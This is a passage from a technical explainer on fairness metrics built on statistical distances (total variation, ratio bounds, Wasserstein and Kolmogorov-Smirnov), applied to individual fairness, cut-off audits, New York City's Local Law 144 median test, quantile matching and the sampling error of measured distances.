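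The theorem limits the difference between the rates, not their ratio, and in the example S's rate is more than twice T's. It also describes only the largest gap the condition allows. Accepting everyone with probability 0.3 satisfies the condition and produces no gap. A small W1 therefore guarantees near-parity under every permitted rule, but a large W1 means only that some permitted rule is far from parity.

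*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) restates the theorem as a requirement that the two groups have similar distributions of features. This is correct only for features the metric uses. If a lender's metric depends only on ability to repay, two groups with the same distribution of that ability are at distance zero, even if their ages and hobbies are very different.

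### Ratios instead of differences

TV overlooks large relative differences in rare outcomes, as with the rarely shown advertisement that only one group ever saw. Dwork and colleagues therefore consider a second way to compare two people's outcomes, based on ratios:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of the natural logarithm of P(a)/Q(a) or Q(a)/P(a), whichever is greater.

If one person might see the advertisement and another never would, D∞ is infinite, so no finite distance between them would permit the difference. Dwork and colleagues also prefer D∞ because the similarity metric doesn't have to be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A distance well below 1 means that two people must have similar chances of each outcome, and a distance well above 1 leaves only a weak constraint. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics, limits the same ratio, so one person's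 record can change the probability of any published result by only a small factor.

TV is never larger than D∞, so every rule that satisfies the ratio condition also satisfies the TV condition, and W1 is still an upper limit on the bias. Dwork and colleagues could not say when rules reach this limit and left a tight characterization as an open question.

Later results on privacy tighten the limit. According to *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023), if D∞ is at most ε, then TV is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) shows that two outcomes are enough to reach this value. The value is never more than ε/2, so the acceptance probability is a 0.5-Lipschitz function of the person, and the bias under the ratio condition is at most W1/2.

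Even the improved bound is not exact. In the three-type example it is 0.10, but the largest gap the ratio condition permits is about 0.095, reached with acceptance probabilities of 0.615, 0.574 and 0.426. A ratio condition lets two people's probabilities differ most when they lie evenly on either side of one half. The pair at positions 0 and 0.1 and the pair at 0.1 and 0.4 share a member, so they cannot both reach their largest difference. Under TV the permitted difference is the same everywhere on the scale, so the W1 bound is exact.

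As of December 2026, no published paper appears to have answered the open question. *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* (2020) studies rules that assign people to cluster centres at random. It extends the earthmover bound to other measures that are never smaller than TV, but it too gives only an upper limit.

### When the groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues use loan advertisements to illustrate the opposite case, in which the groups differ greatly. Suppose S has 100 people and T has 900. A metric based on credit scores divides them into a low class, with 90 people from each group, and a high class, with 10 from S and 810 from T. Let the distance be 0 within a class and 1 between classes. W1 between the groups is then 0.8. A lender can treat similar people similarly and still show its better offer only to the high class, which reaches 10% of S and 90% of T.

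If statistical parity is also required, the lender has to ignore credit scores altogether. Everyone in a class must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, so the two groups' averages can be equal only if both classes have the same chance. Without parity, a hostile lender could replace the weaker offer with a message designed to drive people away, and so lose 90% of S but only 10% of T.

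Their proposal keeps parity and relaxes the similarity condition between members of different groups. It has two steps.

1. Match each member of S to a mixture of members of T, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T and the average distance is as small as possible. Members of S who are close to each other must have similar mixtures.
2. Find the best rule for T alone, using a loss function that also counts the losses on the matched members of S. Each member of S then receives the average treatment of the people in their mixture.

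In the three-type example, suppose the rule now favours higher positions, with acceptance probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. S has an acceptance rate of 5% and T has 25%. An ordinary transport plan could match S's members at position 0 with T's at 0.1, and S's members at 0.1 with T's at 0.4. S's members would then get probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, a difference of 0.3 between people who are only 0.1 apart. The extra requirement in the first step rules this out by limiting the TV between the two mixtures to 0.1. One permitted choice gives S's members at 0 a mixture of 55% position 0.1 and 45% position 0.4, and S's members at 0.1 the reverse. If T's probabilities stay as they are, S's become 0.235 and 0.265, and both groups average 0.25.

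Similar people in different groups may now be treated differently. At position 0.1, a member of S has a 26.5% chance and a member of T has 10%, although the metric counts them as identical. For each member of S, the violation is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment from any member of T exceeds the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation over S is at most the average distance moved in the first step, which is 0.20 here. The actual average violation is 0.10.

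A simpler scheme would require parity and drop every comparison between the groups. The transport step protects better against a firm that deliberately picks the wrong members of S, because it ties each person's treatment to that of the nearest available members of T. Dwork and colleagues add that relaxing these comparisons makes sense when information about distances between the groups is less reliable than information about distances within them.

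### Who decides which people are similar?

The theorem's limit on the gap between groups depends on the metric, so a dispute about outcomes becomes a dispute about the metric. In the biology example, the rule recommended nursing with probability 0.7 to people who had studied biology and 0.1 to others. This rule is allowed only if the metric puts the two kinds of people at least 0.6 apart. The groups' shares of biology students differ by 0.25, so if the distance is exactly 0.6, W1 between the groups is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is also the gap in nursing recommendations. Someone who thinks biology justifies a distance of only 0.2 would reject the rule and limit the gap to 0.05.

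Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They say that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of the framework. Fifteen years later, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) still say, in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, that individual fairness is less common in applied work than group fairness because a metric is hard to specify.

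One response is to learn the metric from experts. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask experts questions such as whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. People find these questions easier than giving a numerical distance. The method assumes that a single true metric exists, that it is a weighted straight-line distance between people's features, and that experts usually but not always name the closer case. Under these and some technical assumptions, Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. An earlier method, which they credit to Ilvento, needed error-free answers and also a few numerical distances.

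The experts' answers are weak evidence for the scale of the metric. In the model of Olson and colleagues, large distances correspond to experts who answer consistently. But consistent answers about which X-ray is closer do not determine how many percentage points of difference in treatment are acceptable. The scale matters because doubling every distance doubles W1.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks people separately which pairs count as similar and how large a gap in scores is tolerable. Communities may answer differently, and satisfying several standards at once can require larger changes to the scores. In one of his examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an existing standard allows neighbours to differ by 1/3. One proposed standard requires the first and second person, and the third and fourth, to be within 1/6 of each other. Another requires this of the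 second and third. Either proposal alone can be met without changing anyone's score by more than 1/12, but meeting both requires changing at least one score by 1/4.

Shah also points out that rules within each community don't prevent unequal treatment between communities. A system could score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1 without breaking any of these rules. The proposal for distant groups avoids this only because it also requires statistical parity.

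People also disagree about whether the metric should include group membership. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment on scores that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers would see pairs of defendants whom a similarity function counts as alike but whose risk scores are very different, and judge whether the difference is fair. If they often find it fair, the function probably counts the wrong people as alike. The paper proposes leaving race out if a function that includes it does significantly worse on this test than one that doesn't. The experiment measures crowdworkers' opinions, so it can inform a regulator's choice of metric but can't show that the metric is just.

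### Exact parity and accurate predictions

Even with an agreed metric, parity and similar treatment can conflict. In *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) take a trained model whose numerical predictions differ between groups and adjust the predictions to satisfy exact statistical parity with the smallest average squared change. This moves each group's predictions to the W2 barycenter, the average distribution described earlier.

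Suppose a college predicts students' grades, and the predictions are spread evenly from 2.0 to 3.0 in one group and from 2.4 to 3.4 in another of equal size. The barycenter runs from 2.2 to 3.2, so the adjustment adds 0.2 to every prediction in the lower group and subtracts 0.2 from every prediction in the higher group. If two students, one from each group, both had a prediction of 2.8, the one in the lower group now gets 3.0 and the one in the higher group gets 2.6.

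A Lipschitz condition on the adjustment would allow two students' results to differ by at most K times the difference between their original predictions. These two students have the same original prediction but different results, so no K is large enough. Xu and Strohmer prove that the condition always fails if the original predictions violate parity and the adjustment is defined for every possible prediction in every group. The most accurate compromises with partial parity also violate the condition. In the example, going halfway would still give the two students 2.9 and 2.7.

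The conflict depends on the assumption about every possible prediction. In the salary example, 80 thousand dollars is the only suggestion that both groups receive, and the barycenter leaves it unchanged for both. The adjustment satisfies the condition with K = 2 for the suggestions that occur. The conflict appears once the model could suggest 70 thousand dollars to a member of either group.

Parity and consistency between individuals conflict only if predictions must also be accurate, since giving everyone the same prediction satisfies both. Xu and Strohmer exclude such solutions as useless. Benítez-Peña and colleagues conclude from a similar argument that enforcing parity necessarily creates inconsistencies between individuals whenever the groups' predictions differ, which is too strong without the accuracy requirement. Xu and Strohmer also show that adding random noise to the optimal adjustment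 does not remove the conflict if the noise averages zero or has the same distribution in both groups.

Parity can be compatible with a looser condition, which requires only that people whose original predictions are within ε of each other get results within δ of each other. Parity is then possible without extra loss of accuracy if δ exceeds ε by at least twice the largest adjustment, which is 0.4 in the grades example. If δ exceeds ε by only half that much, the college can go halfway to parity. In practice, the condition may have to be very loose for this guarantee to apply. For linear predictions of the grades of 20,454 law students, Xu and Strohmer put the largest adjustment at 0.959, so δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.92. That figure comes from an upper bound on the adjustment, so a smaller gap might be enough.

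The conflict also depends on measuring similarity by the original prediction. Xu and Strohmer contrast this with measuring similarity relative to one's own group, so that two students at the same percentile of their groups count as alike. In the grades example, a prediction of 2.4 in the lower group and one of 2.8 in the higher group are both at the 40th percentile, and both become 2.6. Under a metric based on these percentiles, the two groups have identical distributions, so W1 between them is zero and every rule that satisfies the similarity condition also satisfies parity. Dwork and colleagues suggest such a change as one way to handle groups whose distributions are far apart. They connect it with the view that unequal access to resources can leave potential undeveloped, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group more than their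 scores suggest. Someone who rejects that view will call the rule unfair because it gives different results to two students from different groups who both have a prediction of 2.8.

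## What does each distance say about decisions made with a cut-off?

An auditor who knows the cut-off that turns a score into a decision can compare the two groups' selection rates there and needs no other measure. Often only the deciding organization knows the cut-off, or there is more than one. Becker and colleagues cite COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which one organization developed to support others' decisions. Some lenders never apply a cut-off, because they use the score to set a price. Without a single known cut-off, the auditor has to compare selection rates at every cut-off that somebody might use and summarize the gaps. W1, KS and TV are three ways to do this.

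### The average cut-off and the worst one

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 and approves everyone above a cut-off. Group 1 receives scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and group 2 receives 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, each with probability one quarter.

| Cut-off | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
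| From 0.3 to 0.4 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| From 0.4 to 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Above 0.5 | Same as group 2 | Same as group 1 | 0 |

The gap is 0.25 over a fifth of the range, so its average over all cut-offs is 0.05. W1 is also 0.05, because moving group 2's scores onto group 1's raises half of them by 0.1. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, prove that the two always agree for scores between 0 and 1. The gap in selection rates at a cut-off is the gap between the CDFs there, and W1 is the area between the CDFs. Over a range of width 1, an area is the same thing as an average height. (For any other range, one divides W1 by the width.)

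If every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally likely, someone whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 has a 0.1 chance of getting a different decision, because the decision changes only if the cut-off lies between those values. Averaged over the group, the chance of a changed decision equals the average distance the scores move, which is the earthmover distance when they move as little as possible. Here that distance is 0.05, so giving group 2 the same scores as group 1 would change 5% of group 2's decisions on average.

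Parity at one cut-off doesn't guarantee parity at others. In the loan example, the rates are equal at 0.35 but differ by 25 points at 0.45. Jiang and colleagues therefore aim for what they call strong demographic parity, in which the scores have the same distribution in every group. On Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars, one of the methods they compared removed the gap at a cut-off of 0.5 entirely, but the W1 distances between the groups still added up to 0.203.

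The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (KS) is the largest gap at any single cut-off, which is 0.25 in the loan example. TV is larger, at 0.50, because it covers every possible rule, including one that approves only people who score exactly 0.3 or 0.5. No lender would use that rule, but an employer may favour a middle range, rejecting low scorers as unqualified and high scorers as overqualified.

The two groups in the earlier example have test scores with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 6 and 14. If an employer accepts everyone who scores between 41.4 and 58.6, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 0.39, which is the TV. The largest gap at a single cut-off is half of that, 0.19 (KS), and the average gap over cut-offs from 0 to 100 is 0.064 (W1 with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1). On that scale, W1 is never more than KS, because an average can't exceed the maximum, and KS is never more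 than TV, because TV is the largest gap under any rule and a cut-off is one kind of rule.

W1 can be far smaller than the gap in selection rates at the cut-off actually used. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, W1 is 0.02. A cut-off at 0.50 selects everyone in the second group and no one in the first, so KS and TV are both 1. W1 is small because it averages the gap over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and nearly all of them treat the groups alike.

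The problem is smaller if the auditor knows roughly where the cut-off will fall, or if at least one group's scores are spread out. If the lender will certainly choose a value between 0.45 and 0.55, the auditor can average the gap over that range alone, which gives 0.2 instead of 0.02. For the second condition, suppose no stretch of width 0.01 contains more than 2% of one of the groups. A gap of D between the CDFs at some cut-off then has to shrink gradually on at least one side, so it adds at least D²/4 to the area between them. KS is therefore at most twice the square root of W1, and a W1 of 0.02 limits the gap at every cut-off to about 0.28. This guarantee is weak, but it rules out the extreme case, and an auditor can check the condition on a histogram.

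KS and W1 both measure differences in rates, and a small difference can be a large ratio when few people are selected. In the test-score example, a cut-off of 70 selects 0.04% of the group with the narrow spread and 7.7% of the other. These rates differ by less than eight percentage points, but almost everyone selected comes from the group with the wider spread.

### Weighting cut-offs by people

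W1 averages over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so cut-offs in parts of the scale where nobody scores count as much as those where many people do. Rescaling scores can therefore lower W1 even if everyone stays in the same order. In the loan example, a lender could stretch the scale so that group 2's 0.2 becomes 0.29 and its 0.4 becomes 0.49, with all other scores unchanged. This would lower W1 from 0.05 to 0.005.

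Becker and colleagues propose a rank-based version that instead uses the score of a randomly chosen applicant as the cut-off. The applicant is drawn from both groups together, everyone who scores higher is accepted, and the measure is the average gap in selection rates over all such picks. In the loan example with groups of equal size, only two of the eight equally likely picks, the scores of 0.2 and 0.4, give a gap, which is 0.25 each time, so the average is 0.0625 both before and after the rescaling. Becker and colleagues show that this average equals the W1 between the two groups' ranks, where a person's rank is the share of the whole population that scores no higher.

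If the cut-off is the score of a person picked at random from both groups combined, the average gap in selection rates is 0.5 for two equal-sized groups at 0.49 and 0.51. It is also 0.5 for groups at 0.1 and 0.9, because only the order of the scores matters. When one group is much smaller, most picks come from the majority, so a gap in a part of the scale where few of the majority score has little effect on the average.

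A distance does not show which group is favoured, so Becker and colleagues also split it into two parts. One part comes from cut-offs where the first group has the higher selection rate, and the other from cut-offs where the second group does. The parts add up to the total distance, so each can be stated as a percentage of it. For the two groups of test scores, W1 is 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from cut-offs below 50, which favour the narrow group, and half from cut-offs above 50, which favour the wide one. The difference between the parts equals the gap in mean scores, which is zero here. In the loan example, all of the distance comes from cut-offs that disadvantage group 2.

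### Comparing people with the same outcome or qualifications

A gap between groups may come from something that ought to affect the score, such as a difference in repayment rates. Becker and colleagues handle this case by measuring W1 between the two groups' scores separately among people who repaid their loans and among people who defaulted. By the identity above, the two figures are the average gaps, across cut-offs, between the groups' approval rates for repayers and for defaulters.

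Suppose each group has 200 applicants, of whom 160 in group 1 and 100 in group 2 repay.

| Score | Group 1, repaid | Group 1, defaulted | Group 2, repaid | Group 2, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 75 |

Overall, 65% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 score 0.8, so W1 is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. In each group, three quarters of those who repaid and one quarter of those who defaulted score 0.8. Both distances are therefore zero within each outcome, and the whole gap in scores comes from the groups' different repayment rates.

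The same score still corresponds to different repayment rates in the two groups. Of the people who score 0.8, 92% repay in group 1 and 75% in group 2, and at 0.4, 57% and 25% do. Becker and colleagues also measure this difference, as the average gap in repayment at the same score, which is not an earthmover distance. When the gap is large, the lower-risk group bears the other's costs, because a lender that charges by score charges both groups alike. Apart from special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal repayment rates, a score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal scores overall, equal scores within each outcome, and equal repayment at each score.

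A lender can easily satisfy equal repayment rates at each score and still treat applicants unfairly. For example, it could give everyone in group 2 a score of 0.5, the group's average repayment rate. That score would be accurate on average but wouldn't distinguish people who repay from people who don't. Comparing the groups separately among people who repay and people who default avoids this problem, but the lender has to know the outcomes, which it usually doesn't for rejected applicants.

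When no outcome is available, the auditor can compare people with the same qualification. In the biology example, the groups' overall rates for nursing differ by 0.15, but the distance is zero both among people who studied biology and among those who did not. Comparing within qualifications can also reveal a gap that does not appear in the overall distance. Suppose half of each group is experienced, and a model scores experienced men 0.7 and inexperienced men 0.5, but experienced women 0.5 and inexperienced women 0.7. The overall distributions for men and women are then identical, but W1 is 0.2 within each level of experience.

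An auditor who wants one figure has to average the gaps across levels, and the result depends on the weights. If the gap is 0.3 among the experienced and zero among the inexperienced, and 80% of men but 20% of women are experienced, the average is 0.24 with the men's weights and 0.06 with the women's. Few people share each exact value of a factor such as years of experience, so the auditor has to group neighbouring values, and groups that are too broad leave real differences in experience inside them. Choosing which factor to use is harder. If an employer has long promoted men faster, comparing only men and women with the same job title removes the effect of that discrimination from the measurement.

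### New York City's test at the median

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. For tools that produce a score, the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the rule's worked example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Asian women.

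This measure expresses the gap in selection rates at one cut-off as a ratio. It detects the difference that W1 almost misses. When two equal-sized groups score 0.49 and 0.51, a cut-off at the median of 0.50 gives a ratio of zero. It fails on the two groups of test scores because half of each group scores above 50, which gives a ratio of 1, although a cut-off of 60 would select 4.8% of one group and 23.8% of the other.

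*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism with several such pairs. In one, the first group's scores cluster around 50 and the second group's cluster around 20 and 80. In another, the lower halves of the two groups have the same distribution, but the upper halves are centred on 70 in one group and 80 in the other. The medians are equal or nearly equal in every pair, and the test finds no disparity. DCWP's first draft compared mean scores instead, and these pairs pass that test too.

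They then examined scores from a recruitment company for 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models that score people from 0 to 100, and it selected candidates with a cut-off of 50. Comparing each model's scores by gender and by ethnicity gives 20 comparisons. The law sets no pass mark, so they used the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In 16 comparisons, the median and the real cut-off led to the same verdict for every group. In the other four, all about ethnicity, the verdicts differed for one group. The table shows the impact ratios for that group.

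| Model | Group | Ratio of mean scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The disagreement for model 1 means little, since the two ratios are close and fall on either side of 0.8. The disagreements for models 2, 3 and 5 are real. For models 3 and 5, the median test passes a group whose selection rate at the cut-off in use falls short. For model 2, it flags a group whose selection rate at that cut-off is nearly equal to the other group's. The ratio of means never falls below 0.8 for these groups.

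Filippi and colleagues propose replacing the single cut-off with many. Their first measure averages the impact ratio over all shares of candidates that an employer might reject, which resembles the rank-based W1 but uses ratios. Their second is the fraction of those shares at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the two-or-more group, the first measure is 0.83 under model 3 and 0.84 under model 5, so it would also have cleared the group both times. The second is 0.65 and 0.66, which flags the group. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use it. The company's cut-off was known, so a rule based on the impact ratio at that cut-off would have settled all four cases.

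Their calculation counts people who score at or above the median, whereas the rule counts only those above it. This makes no difference when scores are fine-grained, but it can decide the result when there are only a few possible ratings. In the earlier example of applicants rated weak, fair, good or excellent, the median rating of the two groups together is good. Under version D, 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are rated excellent, so the rule gives a ratio of 0.75. Their calculation gives a ratio of 1, because 70% of each group is rated good or excellent.

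How much this matters in practice depends on enforcement and on what follows from a bad result. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 requires no action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in New York City that found 14 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not use a tool that the law covers.

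DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023. The New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was warning the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner and advising them to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The city has also passed a law requiring a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026). The median test still stands, and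 DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no later amendment.

### Moving both groups to one distribution

A designer who wants equal selection rates at every cut-off can change the scores after training. Jiang and colleagues do this with quantile matching, which takes each person's rank within their own group and gives them the score at that rank in a common target distribution. People keep their order within their group, and every cut-off then selects the same share of each group.

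The paper's target is the distribution that changes the fewest decisions, averaged over all cut-offs. By the paper's identity, the expected share of changed decisions is the sum of each group's W1 distance to the target, weighted by group size. The distribution that minimizes this sum is the W1 barycenter, the counterpart of the W2 barycenter described earlier. The two can differ a good deal, because on a line the W2 barycenter averages the groups' scores at each rank, while the W1 barycenter takes their weighted median. With two groups of different sizes, the weighted median is always the larger group's score, so the fewest decisions change if the majority keeps its scores and the minority moves all the way to the majority's distribution.

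In the loan example, suppose group 1 makes up 80% of applicants. Moving group 2 onto group 1's scores changes 5% of group 2's decisions, or 1% of all decisions. Moving both groups to the W2 barycenter changes 1.6% of all decisions. If the groups are the same size, moving them to any target between them changes 2.5%. A designer who also cares which group's decisions change will need another criterion to choose among these targets.

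Jiang and colleagues tried the method on Adult and on German Credit, a standard set of loan records. They also tried penalizing W1 during training. The table gives the error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 and the sum of W1 over all pairs of groups, counting each pair in both directions.

| Method | Adult: error | Adult: sum of W1 | German: error | German: sum of W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 14.2% | 0.806 | 24.8% | 0.103 |
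| Matching to the barycenter | 17.4% | 0.042 | 25.8% | 0.023 |
| Matching to the whole population's scores | 16.5% | 0.059 | 24.8% | 0.025 |
| Penalty during training | 19.9% | 0.044 | 30.6% | 0.003 |
| Penalty, without the group label as an input | 23.0% | 0.023 | 30.6% | 0.010 |

On Adult, matching to the barycenter removes about 95% of the distance and raises the error by 3.2 percentage points. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rises by only 1.6 points, from 19.8% to 21.4%. One would expect this from a method that minimizes changes across all cut-offs and gives no special weight to 0.5. The German data had much less disparity to begin with, and removing most of it raised the error by a percentage point or less.

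If the recorded outcomes differ between two groups, approving equal shares of both makes some wrong decisions unavoidable. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size repay their loans. Even a lender that could foresee every repayment would have to decide wrongly for at least 15% of all applicants to equalize the approval rates. Whether those decisions count as errors depends on whether one trusts the record, which past discrimination may have biased.

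Quantile matching also requires each person's group when making a decision, and Jiang and colleagues note that using this information may be prohibited. Their method in the last row of the table avoids this by using group membership to compute the penalty during training, so the finished model does not take it as an input. On Adult, that model has the smallest remaining distance and the highest error of the five.

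## How much data is needed before a measured distance means anything?

The examples so far have given each group's exact output distribution. An auditor has only a limited sample of outputs from each group, and the shares in a sample differ from the true probabilities by chance. For a figure that can be positive or negative, such as the gap in mean salary, these errors average out over repeated samples. TV and W1 cannot be negative, so when two groups have identical distributions, any mismatch between their samples raises the measured distance, and its average is above zero.

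### The distance between identical groups

Suppose a model recommends four careers with probability 0.25 each to both groups, and an auditor collects 100 answers per group. For any one career, the gap between the two sample shares roughly follows a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n) = √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.061.

As with the normal test scores earlier, the average gap, ignoring its sign, is 0.798 times the standard deviation, or 0.049. Four such gaps add up to about 0.20, and TV is half of that, about 0.10. For k equally likely categories, the same steps give

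average TV between identical groups ≈ √((k − 1) / (π × n)).

With 20 equally likely careers and 100 answers per group, the measured total variation distance averages about 0.25 even when the two groups' true distributions are identical. An auditor could mistake this noise for evidence that a quarter of one group's recommendations would have to change to match the other's. Narrow salary bins also inflate the measured distance, because they create more categories.

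W1 compares the two groups at every score cut-off instead of at every career. Suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the true distance is zero, and we sample n scores from each group. At a score of t, the gap between the two sample CDFs has standard deviation √(2t(1 − t)/n), which follows from the variance that Panaretos and Zemel give for a single sample. With 100 scores per group, the average size of the gap is 0.056 at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. W1 is the area between the two CDFs, so the measured distance averages 0.44/√n, or 0.044 with 100 scores per group.

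| Outputs per group | TV, 4 categories | TV, 20 categories | W1, scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.246 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The average distance that chance alone produces between two groups with the same underlying distribution shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many outputs. When the groups differ greatly in size, this chance distance depends mostly on the smaller one. If one group has 25 answers and the other has 10,000, TV over four careers still averages 0.14 when the underlying distributions are identical, and adding answers to the larger group barely changes that.

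Subtracting the chance figure from the measured distance corrects too much when the groups really differ. If the true probabilities are those of the career example, where TV is 0.20, samples of 100 give an average TV of about 0.21. The upward error is about 0.01, much smaller than the chance figure of 0.10, because noise shrinks a gap well away from zero about as often as it enlarges it. Noise can only enlarge a gap of zero.

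### A permutation test on the career example

Suppose the auditor's 100 answers per group match the career probabilities exactly. Group 1 gets nursing 40 times, engineering 20, teaching 25 and law 15, while group 2 gets nursing 25 times, engineering 35, teaching 20 and law 20. The measured TV is 0.20. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a TV at least that large.

1. Put all 200 answers in one pile, which contains 65 nursing, 55 engineering, 45 teaching and 35 law.
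2. Shuffle the pile, call the first 100 answers "group 1" and the rest "group 2", and calculate TV. One shuffle might give the first group 30, 30, 24 and 16, and the second 35, 25, 21 and 19, for a TV of 0.08.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often TV is 0.20 or more.

If the groups have the same distribution, the real division is equivalent to a random shuffle. The shuffled TVs average about 0.10, and about 2% of them reach 0.20, so the p-value is about 0.02. By the usual 5% standard, the auditor can reject the idea that the groups have the same distribution. With only 20 answers per group in the same proportions, the measured TV would still be 0.20, but shuffled samples would average about 0.22, so the result would not be evidence of a difference.

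The same test works for W1 or any other distance, because only the calculation in the second step changes. The auditor has to shuffle the right units, though. If ten people each get ten answers, the 100 answers are not independent, so the shuffle should move each person's answers together. In a label-swapping audit, the auditor should instead swap the two labels at random within each record.

### A bootstrap interval

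The auditor can use the bootstrap to estimate how large the true TV might be, which a p-value does not show. The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. The auditor draws 100 answers at random from group 1's 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, does the same for group 2, and calculates the TV between the two new sets. Over many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for the career example run from about 0.09 to 0.34.

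These resampled values average 0.21, because resampling adds sampling error a second time. One correction reflects their range around the measured value of 0.20. The range runs from 0.11 below that value to 0.14 above it, so the corrected interval runs from 0.14 below to 0.11 above, or 0.06 to 0.31. With 100 answers per group, both intervals are wide, and the true TV could be about a third of the measured one.

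An uncorrected interval that lies above zero doesn't show that the groups differ, since resampled TVs are almost never exactly zero, even for identical groups. The permutation test is the right way to check for a difference. Panaretos and Zemel also cite a result by Sommerfeld and Munk on Wasserstein distances over a finite list of outputs, a class that includes TV. It implies that the ordinary bootstrap can be inconsistent, meaning that its intervals may stay wrong however large the sample, and that drawing resamples smaller than the original sample fixes this. An interval for each signed gap avoids both problems. For nursing, the gap of 0.15 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28.

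### Statistical significance, size and many pairs

With enough data, any difference becomes statistically significant. If a lender approves 30.0% of one group and 30.5% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, the p-value is about 0.015. If it approves 15 of 50 people in one group and 20 of 50 in the other, the gap is twenty times as large, but the p-value is about 0.3. The first gap may be too small to matter even though it is statistically significant, while the second is large enough to matter but could be due to chance.

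FairLens' *Statistical Distances*, the documentation of a software library for measuring bias, compares the raw COMPAS scores of African-American and Caucasian defendants in a file of 20,281 records. It reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance of 0.26 and a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²⁴¹. The p-value rules out chance, but with this many records a far smaller gap would also have a tiny p-value. The distance is more informative, since it means that at some cut-off the two groups' selection rates differ by 26 percentage points.

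To conclude that a gap is small, an auditor has to choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval lies below it. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough, as the example of the lender with 50 applicants per group shows. With a tolerance of 0.10, the career data are inconclusive, because the interval from 0.06 to 0.31 includes values both below and above the tolerance.

Testing many pairs of groups raises the number of false alarms. If ten groups all have the same distribution, tests at the 5% level will flag about two of the 45 pairs on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below about 0.0011. The career example, with a p-value of 0.02, would not be significant if it were one of 45 pairs. Holm's method is never stricter than the Bonferroni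 correction and often detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

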